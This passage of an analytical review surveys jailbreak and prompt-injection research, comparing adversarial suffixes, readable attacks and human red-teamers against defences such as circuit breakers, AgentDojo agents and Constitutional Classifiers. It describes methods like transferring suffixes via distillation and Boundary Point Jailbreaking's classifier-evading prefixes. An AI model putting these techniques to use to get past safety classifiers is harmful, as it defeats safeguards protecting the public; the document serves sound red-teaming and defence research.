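| 15 | 48% | 54% |
| 25 | 73% | 72% |
| 50 | 84% | 92% |
| 100 | 96% | 99% |

The measured rates are close to what many independent tries, each with a low chance of success, would produce. They are slightly lower than that at 50 and 100 draws, probably because some requests are harder than others. *SALSA* therefore shows that a search that ignores the request can find a working suffix for almost every request, but not that the typical suffix is universal. The suffixes Huang and colleagues selected are much better evidence that a few suffixes are universal.

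*SALSA* concludes that successful suffixes share a general structure, and supports this with a bound on how much the average success rate of the generated suffixes can differ from that of the training suffixes. The bound is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no string in common. The bound is correct, but it barely constrains the success rate of new strings. If a generator never repeats a training suffix, the distance is 1, and the bound allows any success rate from 0% to 100%.

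The generator also worked on requests about different kinds of misuse, such as fraud and psychological manipulation, with a success rate of 85% or 97% depending on the judge. To find out how much the learned structure contributes, researchers would have to give random strings the same 100 tries.

### The transfer claims of 2023

Zou and colleagues introduced GCG in 2023, and its suffixes succeeded on GPT-3.5 but almost always failed on Claude 2. The success on GPT-3.5 still encouraged the belief that a suffix found on one model would work on most others. If that were true, a search on an open model, using little compute, could produce attacks on most commercial products.

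Meade and colleagues tested this belief on 13 open models. They used three of the original combinations of source models, from the Vicuna and Guanaco families, and optimised three suffixes on each. They measured how much each suffix raised the success rate compared with no suffix, so requests a model would have answered anyway didn't count. They also replaced the original judge, a list of refusal phrases, with the classifier Llama Guard.

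The suffixes transferred to some models without preference training, such as MPT 7B and Guanaco 7B, but not to others. The average increase was zero on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling 7B, all of which had preference training.

Meade and colleagues also optimised suffixes on the six models with preference training, separately and in pairs, because suffixes from an easily broken model might be too weak for a better-defended one. The new suffixes did not transfer consistently either. Those optimised on Llama 2 7B failed on Llama 2 13B, and vice versa. Many barely worked even on the model they were optimised on. The three suffixes optimised on Llama 2 13B raised the attack success rate on that model by an average of only 4 percentage points.

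Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 and saw little transfer to GPT-4, so they dispute the general claim more than the original measurements. They argue that most GCG runs fail to find a suffix that works on most other models, but they don't deny that transferable suffixes exist. They later gave the paper the milder title *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, and in its abstract they call the suffixes "not consistently transferable".

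The success on GPT-3.5 may have been a special case. Vicuna, one of the main models used to develop the attacks, was trained on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, so it was partly an imitation of the target.

Huang and colleagues' results help explain why some studies find transfer and others don't. They looked for the best of 50 suffixes for every combination of source and target, each suffix again optimised on a single request. The table shows the share of the 50 requests on which the best suffix worked.

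| Source model | On Llama 2 | On Llama 3 | On Mistral v0.1 | On Mistral v0.2 | On Vicuna v1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 88% | 0% | 34% | 56% | 80% |
| Llama 3 | 0% | 18% | 26% | 84% | 94% |
| Mistral v0.1 | 4% | 0% | 82% | 94% | 100% |
| Mistral v0.2 | 2% | 2% | 80% | 92% | 92% |
| Vicuna v1.5 | 2% | 2% | 42% | 82% | 80% |

These are best cases, because finding the best suffix for a target requires testing all 50 on it. Even so, no suffix from another model worked on more than 4% of requests on Llama 2 or 2% on Llama 3. Vicuna was vulnerable to suffixes from every source. The best suffix from Llama 3 worked on 18% of requests on Llama 3 and 94% on Vicuna. Whether a suffix transfers depends heavily on how easily suffixes jailbreak the target, so a study will find a lot of transfer if it tests mainly weak targets and almost none if it averages over a few suffixes on strong ones.

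Later attacks transferred better. Huang and colleagues added a penalty to GCG's objective for any activation along the refusal direction. They also replaced the stock agreeable opening with the answer the source model gave with that direction removed. On Llama 3, the success rate on individual requests rose from 2% to 50% with the penalty alone and to 58% with both changes. The best suffix worked on 86% of new requests on GPT-3.5 and 22% on GPT-4o, compared with 20% and 2% for plain GCG.

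*SALSA* reached a 45% success rate on GPT-4o with 100 tries per request. AmpleGCG-Plus reached 1% when its suffixes came from one source model, and 22% when they also came from Vicuna and Guanaco. *SALSA* attributes its advantage to its use of three model families. This is reasonable, since suffixes that work on several families are less likely to rely on the quirks of one, but the generators also differed in other ways. Developers have since replaced all of these commercial targets.

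### What a transferable suffix does to the activations

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* set out to explain which suffixes carry over, using four open models and 100 harmful requests. It measures three properties at the end of the prompt:

- Refusal connectivity is how far the activations for the plain request point along the refusal direction.
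- Suffix push is how far the suffix moves them back along that direction.
- Orthogonal shift is how far the suffix moves them in all other directions.

Suppose activations have only two numbers and the refusal direction is (1, 0). The plain request gives (5, 2), and the request with the suffix gives (2, 6). Then the refusal connectivity is 5, the suffix push is 5 − 2 = 3, and the orthogonal shift is 6 − 2 = 4.

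When the study analyzed each property separately, a larger push was associated with more frequent success on every model except Vicuna. On Llama 3.2, for example, a one-standard-deviation increase in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 2.5. A larger orthogonal shift was associated with more frequent success on all four models. When the study analyzed the properties together, the push had a clear positive effect on Vicuna as well. Requests that already pointed strongly along the refusal direction tended to be harder to jailbreak, but this effect was weak on the Llama models.

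The orthogonal shift suggests that successful suffixes do more than suppress refusal. It does not show what else they do, because the measure gives only the size of the shift, not its direction. Two suffixes, or a suffix and a persona prompt, could produce shifts of equal size while changing different parts of the model's internal state.

Most of this analysis concerns success across requests on one model. For transfer between models, the study tested only Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, the harder of the two to jailbreak, worked on Qwen more often than Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama. The three properties affected transfer from Llama to Qwen and success within Qwen in similar ways. Too few suffixes transferred from Qwen to Llama for the analysis to find any reliable effect.

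To test whether these properties cause transfer or only correlate with it, the study then intervened on them. A language model wrote ten rewordings of each request. Those that pointed less strongly along the refusal direction were slightly easier to jailbreak, with correlations of −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. The change in refusal connectivity therefore accounted for less than 1% of the variation in success on Qwen and about 3% on Llama 3.2.

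A second experiment changed GCG's objective on Llama 3.2 to reward a larger push. At the best of six settings, successes rose from 552 to 855 out of 40,000 pairs of suffix and request (1.4% to 2.1%). Rewarding the orthogonal shift instead raised successes from 29 to 53 out of 2,000 pairs. Setting either reward too high made the attack worse than plain GCG.

These gains are in the expected direction but small, and choosing the best of six settings will have inflated them a little. Huang and colleagues gained far more on Llama 3 from a similar idea, but they applied the penalty at every layer. They also counted success only on the request each suffix was made for, while the later study counted it on all 20 test requests. Together, the results suggest that suppressing refusal can greatly strengthen a suffix, but that the push at one layer is too crude a measure to predict which suffixes will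 transfer.

### Models that represent prompts alike

Meade and colleagues asked whether suffixes transfer. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) asked more broadly whether one can predict which jailbreaks of any type will transfer between two given models. They tested 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, making 10,329 prompts, and had every model answer each prompt ten times.

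A judge scored each answer from 0 for harmless or useless to 1 for fully harmful and helpful. Angell and colleagues define a jailbreak's strength on a model as the mean score of its ten answers, and its success as the highest score. If one answer scores 0.9 and the other nine score 0, the strength is 0.09 and the success is 0.9. Nearly one prompt in five received both a 0 and a 1 among its ten answers. A study that collected only one answer per prompt would often have recorded such a jailbreak as simply a failure or a success.

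Angell and colleagues also measured how similarly two models represent text, by comparing which prompts have similar activations in each model. Activations from different models aren't directly comparable, since the lists of numbers can differ in length and the same position can mean different things. They gave each model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the activations at the last token, four fifths of the way through the layers. For each model, they then drew an arrow, or edge, from every prompt to the 100 other prompts with the closest activations.

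The similarity of two models is the number of edges that appear in both graphs divided by the number that appear in at least one. For example, if there are five prompts and each has edges to its two nearest neighbours, each model's graph has 10 edges. If 6 of these appear in both graphs, each graph has 4 of its own, so there are 14 different edges and the similarity is 6/14, or 0.43. Because the prompts are harmless, the measure should not depend directly on how the models refuse.

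Angell and colleagues tested how well a prompt's strength on one model (the source) predicted its success on another (the target), counting a score of at least 0.5 as a success. They did this for all 380 ordered pairs of 20 models. They measured prediction with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeds on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that fails. A value of 0.5 means that strength on the source predicts no better than a guess, and 1 means that it separates successes from failures perfectly. They then averaged the values for the two directions, which left 190 pairs of models.

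Pairs with high similarity always had a high AUROC, but so did some pairs with low similarity. Similar representations thus seem sufficient, but not necessary, for jailbreaks to carry over predictably. The relationship between similarity and AUROC was noticeably tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

AUROC measures how well strength on the source ranks the prompts, not how many of them transfer. If only ten of the 10,329 prompts worked on a well-defended target, and those ten were the strongest on the source, the AUROC would be 1. Some requests are also easier than others on every model, which alone would make strength on one model predict success on another.

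Jailbreak strength may explain a surprising result from Meade and colleagues, who found that suffixes did not transfer from Llama 2 13B to Llama 2 7B, a model of the same family. The suffixes hardly worked even on the 13B model, so they may have been too weak to transfer. This is a conjecture, because Angell and colleagues did not include Llama 2.

### Making one model imitate another

Angell and colleagues then tried to increase the similarity through distillation, in which one model (the student) trains on the answers of another (the teacher). The student was the source of the jailbreaks and the teacher was the target. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B to imitate Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B to imitate Qwen 2.5 7B, and Qwen 2.5 14B to imitate Gemma 2 27B.

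Each student trained for one pass on the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. It also trained on 5,120 examples of its own refusals, to preserve its ability to refuse. The training data included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests. An attacker could train a student on a commercial model's answers in the same way, without sending that model anything suspicious.

The similarity between Qwen 2.5 14B and Gemma 2 27B rose from 0.28 to 0.42. On average, the two models shared about 44 of each prompt's 100 nearest prompts before the training and about 59 afterwards. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 for the other two pairs. Most of the increase came early in the training. When the student and teacher were from the same family, distillation had almost no effect, probably because such models already share much of their training.

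Transfer also increased after distillation. In all three pairs, prompts from the fixed set of 10,329 that were strong on the student succeeded more often on the teacher. Angell and colleagues also used GCG to optimise new suffixes on the students before and after training, and the suffixes from the trained students always transferred better. This experiment is stronger evidence than the correlation across 380 pairs because it changed the source model and kept the target fixed.

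This experiment still leaves some doubt, because Angell and colleagues measured transfer only for jailbreaks above a certain strength on the student, and training can change which jailbreaks those are. If the additional refusals made the student harder to break, only unusually potent jailbreaks would reach the threshold, and those might transfer better to any model. Training the same student on an unrelated teacher's answers would test this. Transfer also did not rise in step with similarity, which Angell and colleagues attribute to measuring similarity at only one layer.

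They conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in the representations that models share, and are not merely a result of safety training failing to generalise. The two explanations can both be true. If two models group prompts the same way, safety training on similar examples is likely to leave the same gaps in both. The failure to generalise would then cause the gaps, and the shared representations would make them coincide.

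### Whether readable attacks transfer better

Readable attacks might transfer better than suffixes, because a pretext means much the same to every capable model. To test this fairly, researchers would have to compare readable attacks and suffixes that are equally strong on the source model, since a strong pretext and a weak suffix would differ in transfer even if readability made no difference.

Angell and colleagues used both kinds of attack, but in very unequal numbers. Only two of their 33 strategies use suffixes from token-level search, taken from earlier GCG work, and these account for 626 of the 10,329 prompts, or 6%. Another strategy is PAIR, and five are persuasive rewordings that a language model writes using techniques people have named. Most of the rest are personas, formatting tricks, ciphers and other devices that people invented. The published results combine all 33 strategies,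 so the correlation mostly describes attacks other than suffixes. The distillation experiment is an exception because it has separate results for new GCG suffixes, and transfer improved for both these and the mixed set.

Huang and colleagues come closest to comparing attacks of equal strength. They ran GCG and AutoDAN, which starts from a hand-written jailbreak and improves it with a genetic algorithm. The table shows how often each attack worked on Llama 3, the source model, for the request it was made for. The other columns show how often each attack's best single result worked on 50 new requests to OpenAI's models.

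| Attack | Llama 3 (source) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 2% | 20% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| GCG with refusal penalty | 58% | 86% | 30% | 22% | 22% |
| AutoDAN | 2% | 72% | 14% | 60% | 56% |

GCG and AutoDAN were equally unsuccessful on Llama 3, but on GPT-4o, AutoDAN's readable prompt worked on 56% of requests and GCG's suffix on 2%. AutoDAN also did better on GPT-4o than the improved version of GCG, which had been far more successful on Llama 3. Adding the refusal penalty raised AutoDAN's success rate to 76%.

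The apparent advantage for readable text rests on a poor match in strength. Both attacks succeeded on only 2% of requests to the source model, or one in 50, which is too few to reveal a difference between them. The tests also included a system prompt that stressed safety. Without such a prompt, AutoDAN's success rate in one case rose from 0% to 32%.

The hand-written starting text makes the result even harder to interpret. It may have worked on GPT-4o before the genetic algorithm changed it, in which case the search on Llama 3 contributed nothing and the attack did not transfer in the usual sense. The experiment would then compare a person's template with a machine's suffix, which differ in more than readability. Running the original template on the same 50 requests would show how much the search added.

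Readable attacks also had no consistent advantage on other open models. When attacks made on Llama 3 were tried on these models with the same requests, AutoDAN succeeded slightly more often than GCG on Vicuna (14% against 12%) and Mistral v0.2 (12% against 8%), but GCG succeeded far more often on Mistral v0.1 (44% against 4%).

The question is open but not difficult to answer, because Angell and colleagues already have the strength of every prompt on 20 models. One could group prompts of similar strength on a source model, then compare how well the suffixes, ciphers, personas and machine-written prose within each group work on each target model. The suffixes in that set came from earlier searches on other models, so a fair test would also need new ones optimised on the source model.

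### Flaws shared by models and flaws shared by attacks

When an attack works on two models, the models presumably share a weakness that it exploits, but other attacks that transfer between them may exploit different weaknesses. Suppose that two models can both read a cipher that their safety training never covered, and that a suffix can stop both from refusing requests they have recognised as harmful. The cipher and the suffix would then transfer equally well, but for different reasons. Developers who fixed one weakness in both models would leave the other in place.

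Distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's harmless answers, made both the mixed set of prompts and the GCG suffixes transfer better. This isn't evidence that personas and suffixes exploit the same weakness, because a student that comes to resemble its teacher in general could take on several unrelated weaknesses at once.

Differences in transfer are more informative, because if two attacks exploited exactly the same weakness, the same one should usually be more effective on every model. Huang and colleagues found a case where the order reversed. With the refusal penalty and Llama 3 as the source model, AutoDAN beat GCG on all four OpenAI models they compared. But GCG beat AutoDAN by 74% to 46% and by 90% to 56% on two open models that had been retrained to resist jailbreaks.

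One of those two was a retrained version of Llama 3, which gave suffixes fitted to Llama 3 an obvious advantage. The other was a version of Mistral, so that explanation does not apply to it. The reversal suggests that the readable prompts and the suffixes depended at least partly on different properties of the target, even though both searches used the same source and the same penalty on refusal.

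## People and machine search against the same defences

A defence that stops a persona prompt but not an adversarial suffix, or the reverse, is evidence that the two exploit different weaknesses. If both exploited the same weakness, a defence that repaired it would stop both.

This reasoning assumes that the failed attack was tested fairly. An algorithm may fail against a new defence only because its designers tuned it for an undefended model, or because it stopped too early. A fair test needs adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises to counter the specific defence.

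The defence also has to act on the weakness itself. A perplexity filter blocks most GCG strings and hardly any persona prompts, but it only filters the wording and doesn't change the model. A limit on the number of queries would stop GCG and barely affect a person, even if both would otherwise have found the same attack. When people and algorithms both get past a defence, they may still have exploited different weaknesses in it.

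### Conversations against defences tested on single prompts

By 2024, developers were reporting defences that cut the success of automated attacks almost to zero. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested four of these defences, all built on Llama 3 8B, against experienced red-teamers. Two of them, RR and CYGNET, alter the model's internal representations to make harmful output less likely. A third, LAT, trains the model against disturbances of its activations. The fourth, DERTA, trains the model to refuse even partway through a harmful answer, which is meant to correct the shallow alignment that Qi and colleagues described.

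The red-teamers worked on 240 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests for testing models. Up to three people tried each request independently, for at most 30 minutes each, in a chat window that showed only the model's replies. Human reviewers and GPT-4o checked the successes. For comparison, Li and colleagues ran six automated attacks, including PAIR, AutoDAN and two token-level searches, GCG and its predecessor AutoPrompt. They also counted the requests for which at least one of the six attacks succeeded.

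People succeeded more often than all six automated attacks combined on each of the three defences that Li and colleagues could run themselves, by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points. On CYGNET, which the researchers could reach only through its developer's interface, people succeeded on 70.4% of requests. CYGNET's developers had reported a 0% success rate for every automated attack, though on a different set-up. Successful attacks took people an average of 12.6 to 17.3 minutes, depending on the defence.

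People also succeeded more often against CYGNET than against RR, although CYGNET had resisted the automated attacks better. This suggests that people and algorithms exploit at least partly different weaknesses, but the evidence is tentative because the automated figures for CYGNET came from its developers' own tests.

Another test covered unlearning, a kind of training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. People spent 240 hours in total on 43 biosecurity questions and recovered answers to 11 more of them than the six automated attacks combined.

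These results don't clearly separate human from machine attacks, because each automated attack was a single prompt, while people could hold a conversation. Of the successful human attacks on HarmBench, 91.62% took more than one turn, and some tactics, such as asking a series of questions that seem harmless one by one, can't work in a single prompt. The weakness may therefore lie in how these models handle long conversations, and an algorithm could exploit that too. Li and colleagues suggest limiting people to one turn in future work, which would help to settle this.

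The automated attacks also ran with HarmBench's default settings, while people revised each attempt after reading the defended model's replies. Li and colleagues cite gradient-based attacks that had recently succeeded, including Thompson and Sklar's *Breaking circuit breakers*, named after the method behind RR. Their own test may therefore show the limits of the standard version of GCG rather than of token-level search in general.

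The algorithms had an advantage too, since GCG and AutoPrompt could use the model's parameters, which people couldn't see. The difference in spending favoured people, because human red-teaming was orders of magnitude more expensive. Li and colleagues warn against reading their figures as a one-to-one comparison, or as proof that people are better attackers.

### Adaptive attacks on twelve defences

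In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences with automated attacks that adapted to the defences, which earlier comparisons had lacked. They used three automated methods: GCG, an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, and an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites candidate prompts. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. For each defence they chose the attacks they thought most likely to work, so no single attack was tried against all 12.

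The table shows five of the defences. The rates for the evolutionary search are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | Token-level search | Attacks written by a language model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO, an optimised protective prompt | 96% | 98% (trained attacker) | Not tested |
| Circuit Breakers, the method behind RR | Not tested | 100% (trained attacker) | Not tested |
| Spotlighting, which marks the trusted text | Not tested | 99% (evolutionary search) | 265 successful attacks |
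| Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Not tested | 95% (evolutionary search) | 178 successful attacks |
| MELON, which compares two runs of an agent | Not tested | 89% (evolutionary search) | 69 successful attacks |

In the 2024 study, people beat Circuit Breakers in conversation, while six standard algorithms mostly failed against it. A year later, a trained automated attacker beat it on every HarmBench request it tried. At least part of the human advantage in 2024 therefore came from weak automated attacks.

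The other defences did little better. Four were separate classifiers that screen for injected instructions. When they protected Gemini 2.5 Pro, the evolutionary search succeeded at least 90% of the time against three and 71% against PIGuard. Another defence, Data Sentinel, tries to detect tampering by checking whether a model can still repeat a secret key. The trained attacker got past it in every case and made the model do the wrong task with over 80% accuracy.

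GCG was tested only against RPO, where it did almost as well as the trained attacker. The more likely explanation is that RPO offered almost no protection, in which case its failures cannot distinguish between the attacks, though GCG's noise and the trained attacker's fluent prose may instead have exploited a shared weakness. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked on models with protective prompts and those that worked on the same models without them.

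The human participants attacked only defences against prompt injection, whereas RPO defends against jailbreaks. They therefore never faced the same defence as GCG.

### The contest over 29 scenarios

Nasr and colleagues directly compared people with the evolutionary search. Both attacked agents in AgentDojo, a test environment in which a model uses tools such as email, calendars and chat to carry out a user's task. A prompt injection succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task. Each scenario combines a user's task, an attacker's task, a model and a defence. People and the search had 29 scenarios in common.

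At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 queries per scenario. Only three people tried every scenario. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

The 100% success rate for people pools everyone's attempts, whereas the search had one run per scenario. As with *SALSA*'s repeated draws, many independent tries are likely to include a success even if each has only a small chance, so a crowd of fairly weak attackers could break nearly every scenario. More runs would help the search in the same way. If every run had an independent 69% chance in every scenario, at least one of three runs would succeed in 97% of scenarios. That estimate is too optimistic, because some scenarios are surely harder than others. But Nasr and colleagues saw large differences between runs and expect restarts to help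 significantly.

Comparing the search with the best individual avoids the pooling. That person scored 75% and the search 69%, a gap of about two scenarios out of 29. Because the person was picked from three after the results were in, 75% is a generous estimate of what a skilled person can do. But participants chose how long to spend on each scenario, so that person might have done better with the same number of attempts at each.

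Counting attempts doesn't make the comparison fair either. People needed fewer queries than the search, but they spent longer on each one, and some participants may have submitted the same text repeatedly. Comparing people and the search by hours or money could produce a different ranking.

The participants and the machine search also had different information and incentives. Participants were not told that a defence might be present. The search received the classifiers' confidence scores as feedback, and a critic model graded each of its attempts from 1 to 10. The competition paid extra for the shortest successful attack, which gave people a reason to shorten attacks that already worked instead of trying unsolved scenarios.

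Results against MELON show how much a description of the defence can help an attacker. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent takes the same actions in both runs, the text it read must have caused them. On Llama 3.3 70B, the machine search succeeded 76% of the time without a description of the defence and 95% when Nasr and colleagues provided one. For people, who had no such description, MELON cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4% on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

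The success rates per submission are hard to interpret, though. People's success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash was 9.3% without the classifier PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. Adding a filter can't make a model easier to attack, so the increase must come from who took part, how hard they tried or what they had already learned.

Three of the published rates for people against defended models are 0.0%, although Nasr and colleagues write that participants defeated every challenge. A few successes among thousands of submissions would round to 0.0%. The competition also required the agent to complete both the user's task and the attacker's, a stricter standard than the one used for the headline results.

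Much of the search's difficulty came from the models rather than the added defences. In a larger set of tests, the search succeeded every time against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence, but only 75% of the time against GPT-5 Mini with no defence. Adding PromptGuard did not change the rate for GPT-5 Mini. Most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so a longer search of the same kind would probably have done little better.

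The contest shows that an adaptive algorithm can roughly match a strong individual at writing prompt injections, but a large crowd still finds attacks that one run of the algorithm misses. A language model wrote the algorithm's candidate attacks, so both sides produced readable text. The contest can't show whether token-level search finds the same weaknesses as people, and its results on prompt injection may not carry over to jailbreaks.

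### Defences trained on one kind of attack

Researchers can also compare attacks by training a model to refuse those from one source, then testing it on attacks from another. If both sets of attacks exploit the same weakness, training against either should protect against both.

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, ran such cross-tests between attackers trained by reinforcement learning. Each attacker was a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that earned a reward when its prompt drew a harmful answer from a small open model. One used GFlowNets, an existing training method meant to keep the prompts varied, but it settled on a few easy subjects, such as finding somebody's home address. For the other, which used the same method, the researchers periodically trained the target to refuse the prompts found so far and restarted the attacker, so that only new weaknesses earned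 a reward.

The second attacker's prompts succeeded 31.28% of the time on a model trained to refuse the first attacker's prompts. The first attacker's prompts succeeded only 0.07% of the time on a model trained to refuse the second's.

Both attackers were language models that started from the same parameters and wrote readable prompts, yet training against one gave limited protection against the other. If training on one source's attacks fails to protect against another's, that is therefore weak evidence that the two sources find different kinds of attack, because a narrow training set can produce the same result. Protection that works in only one direction, as here, suggests that one set of attacks covers most of the other. To compare people with machines, researchers would have to test both directions, with equally varied sets of attacks.

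Most of the prompts that Yun and colleagues print are direct questions about sensitive subjects, with no persona or other disguise. So the test may have measured how many subjects the training covered more than how many techniques it covered.

Nasr and colleagues found a similar failure in defences trained on examples of prompt injection. One of these, MetaSecAlign, let through only 2% of a fixed set of attacks, but the evolutionary search succeeded against it 96% of the time. The trained attacker succeeded against StruQ in every case, usually by writing text that looked like instructions from the system.

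They compare this with earlier work on image classifiers, in which training on a fixed set of altered images gave little protection against new ones. Training worked only when it kept generating new attacks, and it protected only against the type of alteration used. If language models behave the same way, a model trained against a continuing GCG search might resist suffixes but remain vulnerable to persona prompts. Having people attack such a model would be a good way to separate the two weaknesses. Li and colleagues couldn't do this with their data because they deliberately left out defences trained against one particular attack.

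### Thousands of hours against Constitutional Classifiers

The most extensive human test of a single defence was of Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic built to keep its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. The output classifier estimates after every token whether the full reply will be harmful, and can stop it midway. To train both classifiers, Anthropic generated artificial examples from written rules, then translated the examples, reworded them and wrapped them in known jailbreaks.

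With an output classifier in place, an attacker has to overcome both the model's refusal and a separate system with different training. A suffix or persona that stops the model from refusing doesn't make its answer look any less harmful to the classifier. For this reason, Sharma and colleagues expected the output classifier to counter GCG and jailbreaks that fill the prompt with examples of compliance.

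Anthropic first tested a prototype on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in the forbidden subject. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417 hours).

None of the participants' 113 reports answered all ten test questions with even half the detail of a model without safeguards. When Sharma and colleagues required detail similar to that model's, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. One report seemed to succeed completely, but only because a fault let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged the reply. The strictness that made the prototype robust also made it refuse about 44% of ordinary traffic,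 so a usable product would have to be less strict.

Participants tried role-play, the DAN prompt, ciphers, text in images and long conversations. The most successful reports mainly used rewording to make a harmful question look innocent, or instead elicited very long answers that earned points from the automated grader. No successful attempt used the well-known universal jailbreaks, which leave the harmful intent explicit.

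Sharma and colleagues also tested a sample of the participants' prompts on several versions of the system. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time on a model with no safety training, 14% with safety training, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. The low rate on the model with no safety training suggests that participants had changed many questions so much that even a fully compliant model no longer gave the forbidden answer. The classifiers had pushed participants away from attacks that leave the request intact, such as personas, and towards attacks that alter it. The kind of jailbreak people find therefore depends partly on the defence they face.

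Anthropic later held a public contest with a different version of the classifier system. According to the summary in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026), participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats over seven days. Four people got harmful answers to all eight test questions, but only one had a fully universal jailbreak.

Sharma and colleagues also trained a more practical version on a different set of rules, for chemical weapons. It refused more than 95% of 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from its training, compared with 14% for the model alone, and it raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. The defence evidently generalised to new techniques. But the attempts were a fixed set, and Nasr and colleagues' results show that such a test reveals little about how a defence would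 perform against an attacker who adapts.

Anthropic again relied on human red-teamers to analyse the robustness of the successor system, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The British and American government institutes for AI security also tested versions of the system.

### Random-looking prefixes that pass the classifiers

Davies and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, then built an algorithm, Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ), that found universal jailbreaks for these classifiers. BPJ searches for a prefix, a string placed before the harmful question, that keeps the classifier from flagging the exchange. The prefixes look like random fragments of code, names and foreign words, and the question follows in plain language.

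Unlike most of the earlier searches, BPJ uses only whether the classifier flagged each query. Any user of a protected model can see this, but it provides just one bit of information per query, which is very little to guide a search. In a test on a simpler classifier, randomly drawn prefixes made too little progress to succeed, so the strings that work are not arbitrary noise.

The main targets were the classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the input classifier guarding GPT-5, both as they stood in November 2025. Davies and colleagues graded each answer to new biological-misuse questions by how many specific technical details it contained. Both systems scored 0% without the attack, and the table gives their scores with it. The averages exclude empty replies, and the last column gives the best result within 50 queries per question.

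| Target | Queries to find the prefix | Cost | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | 660,000 | $330 | 25.5% | 39.9% |
| The same, with simple follow-up prompting | No new search | Not given separately | 68% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5's input classifier | 800,000 | $210 | 75.6% | 94.3% |

The two targets were tested on different questions, so we can't tell from their scores which has the better classifier. In both cases, a prefix found using a single question also worked on many others, as some GCG suffixes do.

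Anthropic confirmed that BPJ would have met the standard for a universal jailbreak in its bounty programme. It also confirmed that it knew of no earlier fully automated attack of this kind that had succeeded against its classifiers. OpenAI confirmed that BPJ was the first automated attack it knew of to beat GPT-5's input classifier without starting from human-written attacks.

Each query cost a small fraction of a cent, and the search against Anthropic's classifiers made more than twice as many queries as the whole public contest had chats. But the $330 doesn't include the months people spent developing the algorithm. Davies and colleagues also used accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. An ordinary user who set off the classifier that often would probably have lost access long before the search finished.

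BPJ's result also can't be compared directly with the 3,700 hours of human effort, because BPJ attacked a later version of the classifiers, guarding a different model. Anthropic may have strengthened them in the meantime, or loosened them so that they refused fewer ordinary requests. A few people had also beaten both companies' classifiers before BPJ did, so its achievement was to find a way through without a person devising the string.

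The complete attack still relied on a jailbreak found by people. BPJ's prefix only got past the classifier, so Davies and colleagues added a simple human-found jailbreak to stop the main model from refusing. They didn't test whether BPJ could do this too. They note that people routinely get past a model's safety training but struggle with dedicated classifiers, so it made sense to divide the work this way.

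The prefix also differs from the rewordings that did best in Anthropic's first test. The rewordings made the question itself look harmless, whereas BPJ leaves the question unchanged and adds text that changes the classifier's output. This resembles the difference inside chat models between attacks that disguise harm and GCG suffixes, which leave it visible. The comparison covers only what happens to the request, because Davies and colleagues could not observe the classifiers' activations.

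They recommend that companies watch for suspicious patterns across many queries, because checking each exchange separately is unlikely to stop BPJ. Such monitoring could make the search impractical without changing how the classifier responds to the finished prefix. It would do less against a person who needs only a few dozen attempts, or against anyone who copies a prefix somebody else found. If monitoring stopped BPJ in this way, it would show that people and machines search differently, not that they exploit different weaknesses.

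### What each side broke alone

In each of these comparisons, people or algorithms broke something the other had not. In 2024, people got harmful answers from defended models on many requests where six standard attacks had failed. In 2025, people succeeded in the 31% of AgentDojo scenarios where one run of the evolutionary search failed. BPJ found a type of string that contest participants could not realistically have found by hand, though people had already beaten the same kind of classifier by other means.

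These results don't show whether people and machine search exploit different weaknesses, because the side that failed always lacked something else too, such as a second turn, another run or several hundred thousand queries. Some of the differences also disappeared when later attacks succeeded, as when the trained attacker beat Circuit Breakers. If an attacker succeeds once it has more resources, its earlier failure was not evidence of a separate weakness.

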